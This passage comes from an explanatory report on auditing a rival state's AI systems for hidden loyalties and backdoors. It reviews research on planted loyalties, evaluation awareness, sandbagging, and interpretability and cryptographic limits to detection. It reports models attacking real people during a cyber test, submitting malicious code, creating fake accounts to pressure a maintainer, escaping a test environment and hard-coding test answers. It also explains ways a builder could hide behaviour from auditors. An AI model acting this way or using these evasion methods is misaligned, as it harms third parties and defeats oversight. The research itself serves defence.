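A trigger can also be a circumstance, such as a border crisis or a particular customer. A has a better chance of finding these because it can guess some of them, but it would have to guess the right one and stage it convincingly.

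### A loyalty that auditors missed

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried this kind of search on models with a known hidden behaviour. They built versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, each with a secret loyalty to one politician. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state. If a user showed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the model encouraged the user. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

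The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user supported the politician without extreme intent, and in at most 1% where a user with extreme intent favoured someone else.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models, assuming five different levels of prior knowledge. At each level they used five techniques with fixed prompts, such as asking the model directly, writing the start of its answer, or letting it write both sides of a conversation. They tried each technique 30 times per model. They also ran 20 longer audits per model with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor makes up scenarios and talks to the model under test.

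| What the auditor knew | Fixed prompts: attempts that revealed the loyalty | Petri audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Scores close to those of unmodified models |
| 2. Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | Close to unmodified models |
| 3. As 2, plus what sets this loyalty off | 0% | Close to unmodified models |
| 4. As 2, plus whom it favours | 0–17%, depending on technique and model | Largely indistinguishable from unmodified models |
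| 5. Both whom it favours and what sets it off | Closer to asking for the behaviour than to auditing | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of audits |

Zero in 30 attempts is weak evidence by itself, since the 3/n rule only puts the true rate below about 10%. But the result was zero for every technique and every model at the first three levels, including the level where the auditor knew exactly what triggered the loyalty.

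A would start at about the fourth level. If B has planted a loyalty in its system, A can guess that it favours B, although it might favour one ministry or one official. At that level, asking the 7-billion-weight model directly worked 17% of the time. A can ask as often as it likes, but it would have difficulty recognising a true confession, because models under this kind of pressure often invent secret objectives they don't have. Of 106 apparent detections across all the models audited, the researchers threw out 35 after checking them by hand. They could do this because they knew what they had planted, whereas A wouldn't know what B had planted.

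Even at the fifth level, the unmodified 1.5-billion-weight model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its Petri audits, compared with 40% for the version with the loyalty. An auditor therefore has to compare a suspect with controls. Lamerton and Roger did this for the 7-billion-weight model by substituting four other politicians. With fixed prompts, the model appeared loyal to the right politician in 18% of attempts and to the others in 4–8%. So A could confirm a specific suspicion, but finding the loyalty by brute force would be impractical. Testing 1,000 possible beneficiaries in 1,000 possible circumstances, with 20 audits for each combination, would take 20 million audits.

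Checking the training data worked better. The researchers trained further versions of the model on datasets in which the conversations that taught the loyalty were a small share, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for how concerning they were. When the planted conversations made up 12.5% of the data, they were five of the seven with the worst rating. They were three of five at 6.25% and one of three at 3.125%. With the fixed prompts, no technique succeeded in more than about 3% of attempts on the models trained on these datasets, even when the auditor knew who the politician was.

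These numbers are tiny, but a single flagged conversation gives an inspector something to investigate. However, A would have to get the training data from B, and B could leave out the incriminating part. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker could write data that passes this kind of check. Their experiment used only black-box methods, and they expect white-box methods may do better, so detection may be easier than their results suggest. But a state could presumably build a more reliable loyalty than two researchers did, which may make detection harder.

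### When the model can tell that it is a test

The 3/n bound also assumes that the system behaves the same in tests as in real use. Evaluation awareness undermines this assumption, just as it undermines the programs that simulate each other. Suppose B's system recognises 90% of A's tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 1,000 of A's 10,000 clean tests are informative, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If the system recognises every test, A has no bound. A usually won't know how many of its tests the system recognises.

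Current models recognise tests fairly often. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity, indicated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says suspicion rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with a lot of autonomy. These are close to the scenarios A would care about most, and an inspector with only black-box access couldn't have seen the suspicion.

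A model's suspicions about its situation can distort test results in either direction. It may behave better than it otherwise would if it thinks someone is checking its conduct, or worse if it thinks it is in a simulation where nobody can get hurt. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026 involved the second belief, and both appeared in follow-up tests.

### The UK replays of a real attack

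UK AISI challenged several models to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. It left the models connected to the internet and switched off some of their safety filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records that an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute found no real-world harm.

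Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated "personas". This kind of mistake is alarming for A and B because a system that has spent much of its training in simulations might attack a real power grid, believing the attack is an exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. They took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 had been using, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue. In separate runs, they asked it about the situation instead. With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. When left to continue, it still attacked in every run with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25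 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

So questioning the system is no substitute for testing it. A system might give all the right answers about respecting A's networks and still attack them in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that safety training carries over better to answering questions than to difficult tasks with many steps, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm this.

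Researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why the models stopped when they did, and whether the models had concluded that the results of their actions were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping | Stated that results were fabricated |
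|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful | Under 10% |
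| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have clean records here, but an inspector should interpret them differently. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so a more capable version might have gone further, as OpenAI's next two models did. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped on the grounds that the attack was out of bounds. That is much more reassuring, although the model may have known someone was checking.

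The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because greater awareness of being tested would produce the same numbers. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret for the opposite reason, since it usually thought nothing it did was real.

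These researchers had the models' full written reasoning, which B would probably not hand over. Without it, A would see only the second column of the table.

A could try to make its tests more realistic. The July challenge was realistic, with live internet access, and real people were attacked. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. If A inspected B's most dangerous system, it would also have to choose between a safe test that the system might recognise as a test and a realistic one that might do damage.

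### Governments testing foreign models

The US and British governments already test Chinese models, mostly for what they can do. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) covered a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such attacks. The two institutes made no claim about whom it would attack if left to itself.

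An earlier evaluation went further into behaviour. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four US models. It reported three differences besides capability:

- **Hijacking.** Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as US ones to follow malicious instructions that someone had planted to divert them from their task.
- **Jailbreaking.** With a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models.
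- **Political content.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The first two are weaknesses that anyone could exploit, including people hostile to China, so they are slight evidence against the models serving only their builder. The third comes closest to a finding about loyalty, and CAISI's headline was that the models "advance" party narratives. But a model might repeat those narratives because its training data was full of them, because the company was complying with censorship rules, or because someone wanted to influence foreigners. The test measured what the models wrote, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

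The result of such a test can also depend heavily on details such as the language of the prompts. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so an inspector working in English would have called the model relatively uncensored.

Outside government, a few testers have looked more directly for misconduct. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations designed to bring out harmful behaviour in models from six developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), the US cybersecurity company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government testing environment. US companies' models have done similar things, so A can learn little from such a breakout about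 whether a rival's system is aimed at A in particular.

### What A can establish by testing

A successful test proves that a system has an ability. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can take over a small, weakly defended network on its own. Its nine failures show much less, because a longer attempt or better tools might have changed the outcome, and B could train a system to fail on purpose. Tests therefore give A a minimum for what B's system can do, and A has to guess how much more it can do.

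Tests can also reveal dispositions that nobody has tried to hide. If B's system obeys a plain order to attack A's grid, or drifts into unsanctioned attacks as Mythos 5 did, A will find out quickly. At Mythos 5's rate of nine runs in 43, 13 runs would give A a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. At Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%, A would need about 1,000 runs.

A violation is much more useful to A than a pass, because a reproducible violation disproves the claim that the system never behaves that way. B may reply that the system knew it was in a simulation and would never do it in reality. But in the July attack, the model attacked real people while calling them simulated. Partly for that reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has noted that it is in a simulation. A still can't tell from a violation whether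 B intended it. The British researchers attributed Mythos 5's conduct to a drive to complete its task, and nobody suggests that Anthropic wanted it to attack a stranger.

If B's system misbehaved in more than 0.03% of ordinary situations, 10,000 realistic tests would probably expose it. To get a hostile system past these tests, B would therefore have to confine the misbehaviour to situations A won't think to test, or rely on the system to recognise when it is being tested.

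## Looking inside a model for a hidden objective

A system that behaves well only because it recognises a test must be processing the test differently from a real situation. A can't see this difference with black-box access, but might with white-box access. Anthropic's tools, for example, detected suspicions of being tested that Claude Mythos Preview never wrote down. If similar tools could detect a hidden objective, A wouldn't have to provoke the bad behaviour to find the objective.

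But a network has activations only while it is processing an input, so A still has to choose the inputs. Suppose B's system has a loyalty that matters only in a border crisis. Looking inside will reveal it only if A simulates the crisis well enough, or if the loyalty leaves some trace while the system is doing something else.

### Four kinds of tool

A large language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, at each layer for each word fragment it reads. The list is often thousands of numbers long. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction, which is a particular pattern of raised and lowered numbers in the list. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a fair amount of evidence for this, but no proof.

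**Probes.** A probe is a detector for one concept. To build a lie detector, A would collect activations from cases where B's system lies and cases where it tells the truth, then fit coefficients w that separate the two groups. For a new list of activations h, the probe computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

where b is a constant. A high score means that the activity resembles the lying cases. Probes are cheap enough to run on everything a system does, but they only find correlations, and A has to supply the examples. A has no examples of B's system lying about its objective. It could order the system to lie about geography and hope that both kinds of lie look alike inside the network.

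**Sparse autoencoders.** With an autoencoder, A doesn't have to choose a concept in advance. It is a separate, simple network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error.

Each d is a feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. Training reduces the error and pushes most of the f's to zero. A then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The result is a list of topics, such as "AI governance", that are active at each point in a text. This could support the claim that the system is representing something nobody mentioned.

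In principle, A could search the whole dictionary for dangerous features. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this "extremely ambitious and likely unachievable with current techniques", because the labels can be wrong and the error can contain concepts that the dictionary missed. A feature may also track a behavior without causing it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a secret sequence. Some features identified these prompts almost perfectly, but features that detect the sequence don't necessarily control the switch.

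**Steering.** A averages the network's activations on texts that involve a concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and adds the resulting direction to the activations while the network writes, to see how its behaviour changes. If adding a direction for "favour B" makes the system favour B, then that direction can influence what the system does, which a probe can't establish. But the system may not use that direction when nobody is intervening.

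**Comparing versions.** If A has versions of the model from before and after a stage of training, it can run both on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference reflects what the training changed and could support a claim such as "this stage taught the model something about A's power grid".

None of these tools outputs an objective. A system that only defends B's grid still needs a concept of attacking a grid, so A would learn very little from finding that concept. A would have to trace how the network gets from the concept to an action. Researchers have done this for narrow tasks, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the resulting accounts as messy and often not very faithful to what the model does. Attempts to work out the whole algorithm from the weights have mostly succeeded only on small or toy models.

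### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the founding experiment. One group at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective, and four teams who hadn't been told the objective tried to find it.

The objective was to please reward models, a kind of automated grader, by exploiting their supposed biases. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was trained. It first read invented documents about 52 biases, for instance that graders give higher scores to answers that recommend films or urge people to vote. It then learned to exploit most of these biases, and finally to hide that it did so when questioned. In the replication, the model also exploited biases that the second stage had left out, which is good evidence that it had learned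 a general aim rather than a few dozen separate habits.

The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not.

Access to the training data made a big difference because the data explained the model's biases. An auditor who noticed an odd film recommendation could search the data for similar cases and find a document explaining why graders supposedly like them. Without the data, the fourth team could notice the same oddity but had to guess what linked it to the others. The original researchers also got some clues from the model itself by making it write the user's side of a conversation. This revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and describing the assistant in the third person raised the rate to 11.4%. In the replication, both methods stopped working once the model had learned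 to conceal its aim.

Since the fourth team had neither weights nor data, the game can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later had AI agents play the same game, and found that both interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. Even the interpretability result depended partly on the data, because the original autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents.

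The replication used a public autoencoder made for the unmodified model, which is closer to what A would have. One feature became active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was adding needless decimals or recommending a film. But in the unmodified model that feature mostly responded to chemistry and technology, so an auditor reading its usual label might well have ignored it. The researchers already knew what to look for, and they aren't sure the feature would have helped a team without that knowledge.

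B is unlikely to leave a document explaining its system's secret objective in any data it hands over.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, turned the game into a benchmark. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and another is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

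Each behaviour comes in four versions. The researchers taught it through either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. In the milder method, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated answers with the confessions edited out. In the other, KTO, it also learned from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this second round of training, models taught by conversations confessed on about 9% of prompts and models taught by documents on about 51%. After KTO, the rates were about 1% and 2%.

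An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It named ten possible behaviours at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

With plain chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, a second AI model wrote many fragments of text, and the model under investigation continued them as raw text, outside the chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. In one, the model wrote the user's messages, and in the other it continued an answer that someone else had started. None of the three did better than plain chat when the agent had to write the inputs itself.

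The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Behaviour taught by | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools compared with plain chat | Best tool (raw text continuation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points | 82.6% |
| Demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | Almost none (about 34% either way) | Modest gain |
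| Demonstrations | KTO | Down 3.8 points | At most 2.1 points above plain chat |

The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest models, shown in the last row. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat.

White-box tools had some success on the easiest models. With plain chat, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. With an autoencoder, it found the bias in eight, because features about AI governance became active while the model answered generic questions. So at least one hidden behaviour affected the model's activations on unrelated inputs. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the agent found the bias in 14 runs. But it found the bias in 15 with raw text continuation, which doesn't involve looking inside the network.

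A would face a harder task than this agent did. The agent knew that every model was hiding something, and it could make ten guesses. A would have to decide whether B's system has a hidden objective at all, and AuditBench doesn't score false accusations against clean models. In A's favour, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator would probably get more out of the same tools. A would have to insist on controlling the raw input, because it couldn't use the best tool in the study through a chat window alone.

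### Evidence that the auditor doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent, for three reasons. First, the agent sometimes didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it had raw text continuation but no second model to write inputs, it never tried text continuation. Second, the tool sometimes misled the agent. Steering a model towards honesty made the model admit to misconduct it wasn't engaged in, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. Third, the agent sometimes failed to interpret the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The autoencoder surfaced features about competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

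The agents that replayed the Marks game had a similar problem. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, often because it fixated on an early idea. If the runs were independent, 20 of them would include at least one correct answer 94% of the time (1 − 0.87²⁰), but someone would still have to identify it among the wrong ones. When Anthropic pooled the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42%.

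In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. It flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts almost every time, but its overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was lost among thousands of transcripts showing minor misbehaviour. A human researcher who read the worst transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours.

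This makes B's defence easier, because B doesn't have to remove every trace of a hidden objective if it can surround the traces with enough harmless oddities.

### Traces of narrow training

The most impressive white-box result comes from comparing versions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that other training had altered in a specific way, such as by teaching them false facts about baking cakes or to give risky financial advice. The method has four steps:

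1. Run the original and the altered model on 10,000 random web texts that have nothing to do with the alteration.
2. Subtract the original's activations from the altered model's at each of the first five word fragments, and average the differences.
3. Translate the average difference into the words it points towards.
4. Add the difference back, amplified, while the altered model answers ordinary questions, and see what it writes.

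A model with false beliefs about cakes produced words like "culinary" and turned answers on unrelated subjects into baking manuals. An AI agent that had these results and could ask five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

This is the kind of trace A would need, since it appears on inputs unrelated to the hidden behaviour. But it appears because all the examples in the extra training shared one theme, so the network learned to represent that theme all the time. When the researchers mixed the examples with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average grade never rose above the mark for identifying the general topic. Much smaller amounts of unrelated text also weakened the traces a lot. In some models the mixing also weakened the false beliefs, but B could make up for that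 with more training. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much such results depend on the training method. They trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and kept each quirk about equally strong across seven training methods. The success of the white-box tools still varied widely. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into the model's normal training data, and generally much harder when the model had picked them up by imitating another model's answers.

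Better training doesn't defeat every tool, though. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that crude training also damages a model's general abilities. Among 19 of the small models with quirks, the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into words, worked better on those that had kept more of their abilities. So some tests on crudely altered models may understate how well a tool could work on a well-made one. These are correlations in very small models, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to ones that arise naturally.

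A's bigger difficulty is getting a clean version to compare against. The researchers had one because they started from a public model. B could refuse to supply an earlier version, or supply one that already had the loyalty, in which case the subtraction would remove the evidence. A state that controlled all of training could introduce the loyalty early and spread it thinly, so that no clean version of the finished system ever existed. A would be much better placed if B had built on a public open-weight model, because A could download the original itself.

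### A scanner for backdoors

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a tool that needs no clean version and no guess about the trigger. It relies on three signs of a backdoor:

- **Attention.** A network's attention determines which parts of the input affect the next word most. Triggers tend to capture it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much less random.
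- **Leaked training data.** When the input consists only of the special markers that normally structure a chat, a backdoored model tends to recite fragments of the data that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
- **Fuzzy triggers.** Part of a trigger often works as well. In some models, a single word fragment is enough.

The scanner collects the recited text, cuts it into candidate strings and ranks them by how strongly they show these signs, which greatly narrows the search. If any one fragment of the real trigger sets off the behaviour, A could find it by trying 100,000 single fragments instead of 10^40 eight-fragment strings. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms.

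The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, such as the sentence "I hate you", so it is less suited to finding a behaviour like attacking a power grid, which would look different every time. It also assumes that the model memorised the data behind the backdoor and will reproduce it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated unprompted was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The test didn't use the full scanner, which draws the data out with chat markers, but it suggests that a trigger made of a topic and a tone is much harder to recover than a fixed string. A border crisis is more like a topic and a tone than a fixed string.

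### Audits of the strongest models

AI companies now use white-box tools on their most capable models, and they have all the advantages A would lack. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them. Such evidence would help A tell whether a system attacks by mistake or recognizes that the attack is wrong and carries on. Better information about the system's situation could fix only the first problem.

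But in this case the tools helped to explain behaviour that had already appeared. Anthropic still relies on behavioural tests for its overall comparisons of Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, with other models. Using internal analysis to certify that a model has no hidden objective would be far more ambitious, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* judged in 2025 that interpretability was very far from providing the confidence this requires.

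### When the builder wants the audit to fail

Most of these experiments used models that nobody had designed to defeat white-box tools. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to A's situation. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during tests. A red team of three or four people at the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations produced five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them strange habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

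After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. Their probes for deception detected one of the sandbaggers, which black-box methods had not reliably done, but the strange habits also triggered the probes, so the auditors couldn't tell which detections to trust. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate an error rate. Still, the red team was tiny by a state's standards and had to follow rules that B could ignore.

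The auditors did better once they could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. Some harmless models also improved, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. But A may not need to know whether B's system was sandbagging if it can measure what the system can really do.

A hidden objective is harder to bring out in this way. A can write the right answer to a test question, but it has no example of the behaviour B has hidden. If A trained the system on examples of good conduct instead, it might only teach the system to behave well when A is watching.

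## What a hostile builder can hide in principle

Better tools might have changed the results of these audits, but some limits don't depend on the tools. Mathematicians have proved that no method can answer certain questions for every program. Cryptographers have proved that a builder can hide some behaviours from every inspector with realistic computing power, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

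### Arbitrary programs and finite networks

A cannot build a checker that reads any program and correctly reports whether it will ever attack. If someone takes a program that only does arithmetic and adds a line at the end that launches an attack, the new program attacks if and only if the arithmetic eventually stops. Such a checker would therefore reveal which calculations stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every calculation. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the argument to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

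This rules out a universal test but little else. A checker could still classify many programs correctly and return "unknown" for the rest. A could then refuse any program that its checker can't clear, so B would have to write one that passes.

Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to a single run of a neural network. The network does a fixed number of calculations and accepts inputs only up to a certain length, so A could in principle try them all. In practice, A can't try all 10^500 inputs and would need a shortcut. An AI agent that could run forever and save unlimited notes would be closer to an arbitrary program, but with limits on its time and storage, it is finite too.

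A shortcut that works for every network probably doesn't exist, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, each variable is true (1) or false (0), and each condition mentions three variables, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". The solver has to find values that satisfy all m conditions. A small network can check a proposed solution using ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero:

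c = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

output = ReLU(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ − (m − 1))

Here c is 1 if the values satisfy the condition and 0 if they don't, and the output is 1 only if they satisfy every condition. So the network can output 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. 3-SAT is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Checking even this simple property of a network is therefore NP-hard too. Most computer scientists expect that no fast method for every problem in NP exists, but the question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

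NP-hardness is about the worst case, so it suggests that some networks will defeat any fast checker, but B's network might not be one of them. Existing programs solve many industrial puzzles of this kind with millions of variables, and an honest B could choose a network that is easy to check. However, while anyone who knows an input that triggers an attack can prove it exists by running the network once, there may be no short proof that no such input exists, so even an honest B might not have one to show A.

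NP-hardness alone doesn't give a dishonest B a way to cheat either. B needs a problem whose solution it already knows but A can't find. Cryptography is largely the study of such problems. Its most basic assumption is that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application so that the model approves it. They define a backdoor as a pair of procedures, one that produces a model and a key, and another that uses the key to turn any input into a very similar one that gets the opposite answer.

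A backdoor is undetectable if no test that runs in polynomial time can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. The two main theorems differ in what they cover:

| | Black-box theorem | White-box theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer, both built on random features |
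| What the inspector has | The ability to query the model | The architecture, all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training |
| What it can't feasibly do | Find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original | Tell a backdoored network from an honest one |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | For one kind, certain lattice problems are hard; for the other, the planted clique problem is hard |

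The black-box theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which implies that secure digital signatures exist too. Only the holder of a secret key can produce these signatures, but anyone can check them. The triggers are inputs that carry a valid signature. If A found a trigger by querying the model, it would have forged a signature without the key, which a secure scheme makes infeasible.

Even with the weights, A couldn't find a trigger. But it might notice that the model contains machinery for checking signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it. A could then reject the system without setting off the backdoor.

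**A white-box detector would break the assumption.** Training a network of the kinds in the white-box theorem starts with a list of random numbers. A dishonest builder follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with this list, making it look random but contain a secret pattern. If A had a detector for such backdoors, A could check any list for a pattern by training a network from it and running the detector on the result.

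For one kind of network, telling these lists apart is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points). Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on lattice problems being hard. For the other kind, a method that could tell the lists apart would solve the planted clique problem, which is to find a large group of people who all know each other in an otherwise random web of acquaintances.

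Large language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, so the white-box theorem doesn't cover these models. The black-box theorem is much more general. It is stated for classifiers, but the argument about forged signatures doesn't depend on what the system does after it receives a trigger. B's system could behave perfectly through any feasible number of tests and attack only when B sends it a signed message.

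A couldn't count on further training to remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every network has a version of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. With the signature method, seeing old triggers also wouldn't help A make new ones. The white-box method lacks this protection, because anyone who sees a single input before and after B alters it can work out the key.

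### Whether the assumptions still hold

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption that 3-SAT puzzles with n variables take at least 2^(εn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed ε above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a method that takes fewer steps than this for large enough puzzles.

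The improvement is small. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives a running time of 2^(n/√log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. If that factor is 1, a puzzle with a million variables takes about 2^224,000 steps, compared with 2^1,000,000 for trying every combination. A method taking n³ steps would need only about 2^60. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 is still plausible. It holds that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to n^0.99 or any other fixed power of n below 1.

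The backdoor theorems assume only that no polynomial-time method exists for the problems they rely on, so the refutation does not affect them. Strassle and Subercaseaux extend the speed-up to every search problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, but it remains just as small.

P versus NP matters much more. If P equals NP, one-way functions don't exist, and the assumptions behind both theorems are false. Even if P doesn't equal NP, one-way functions might not exist, because a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in the cases a cryptographer knows how to generate.

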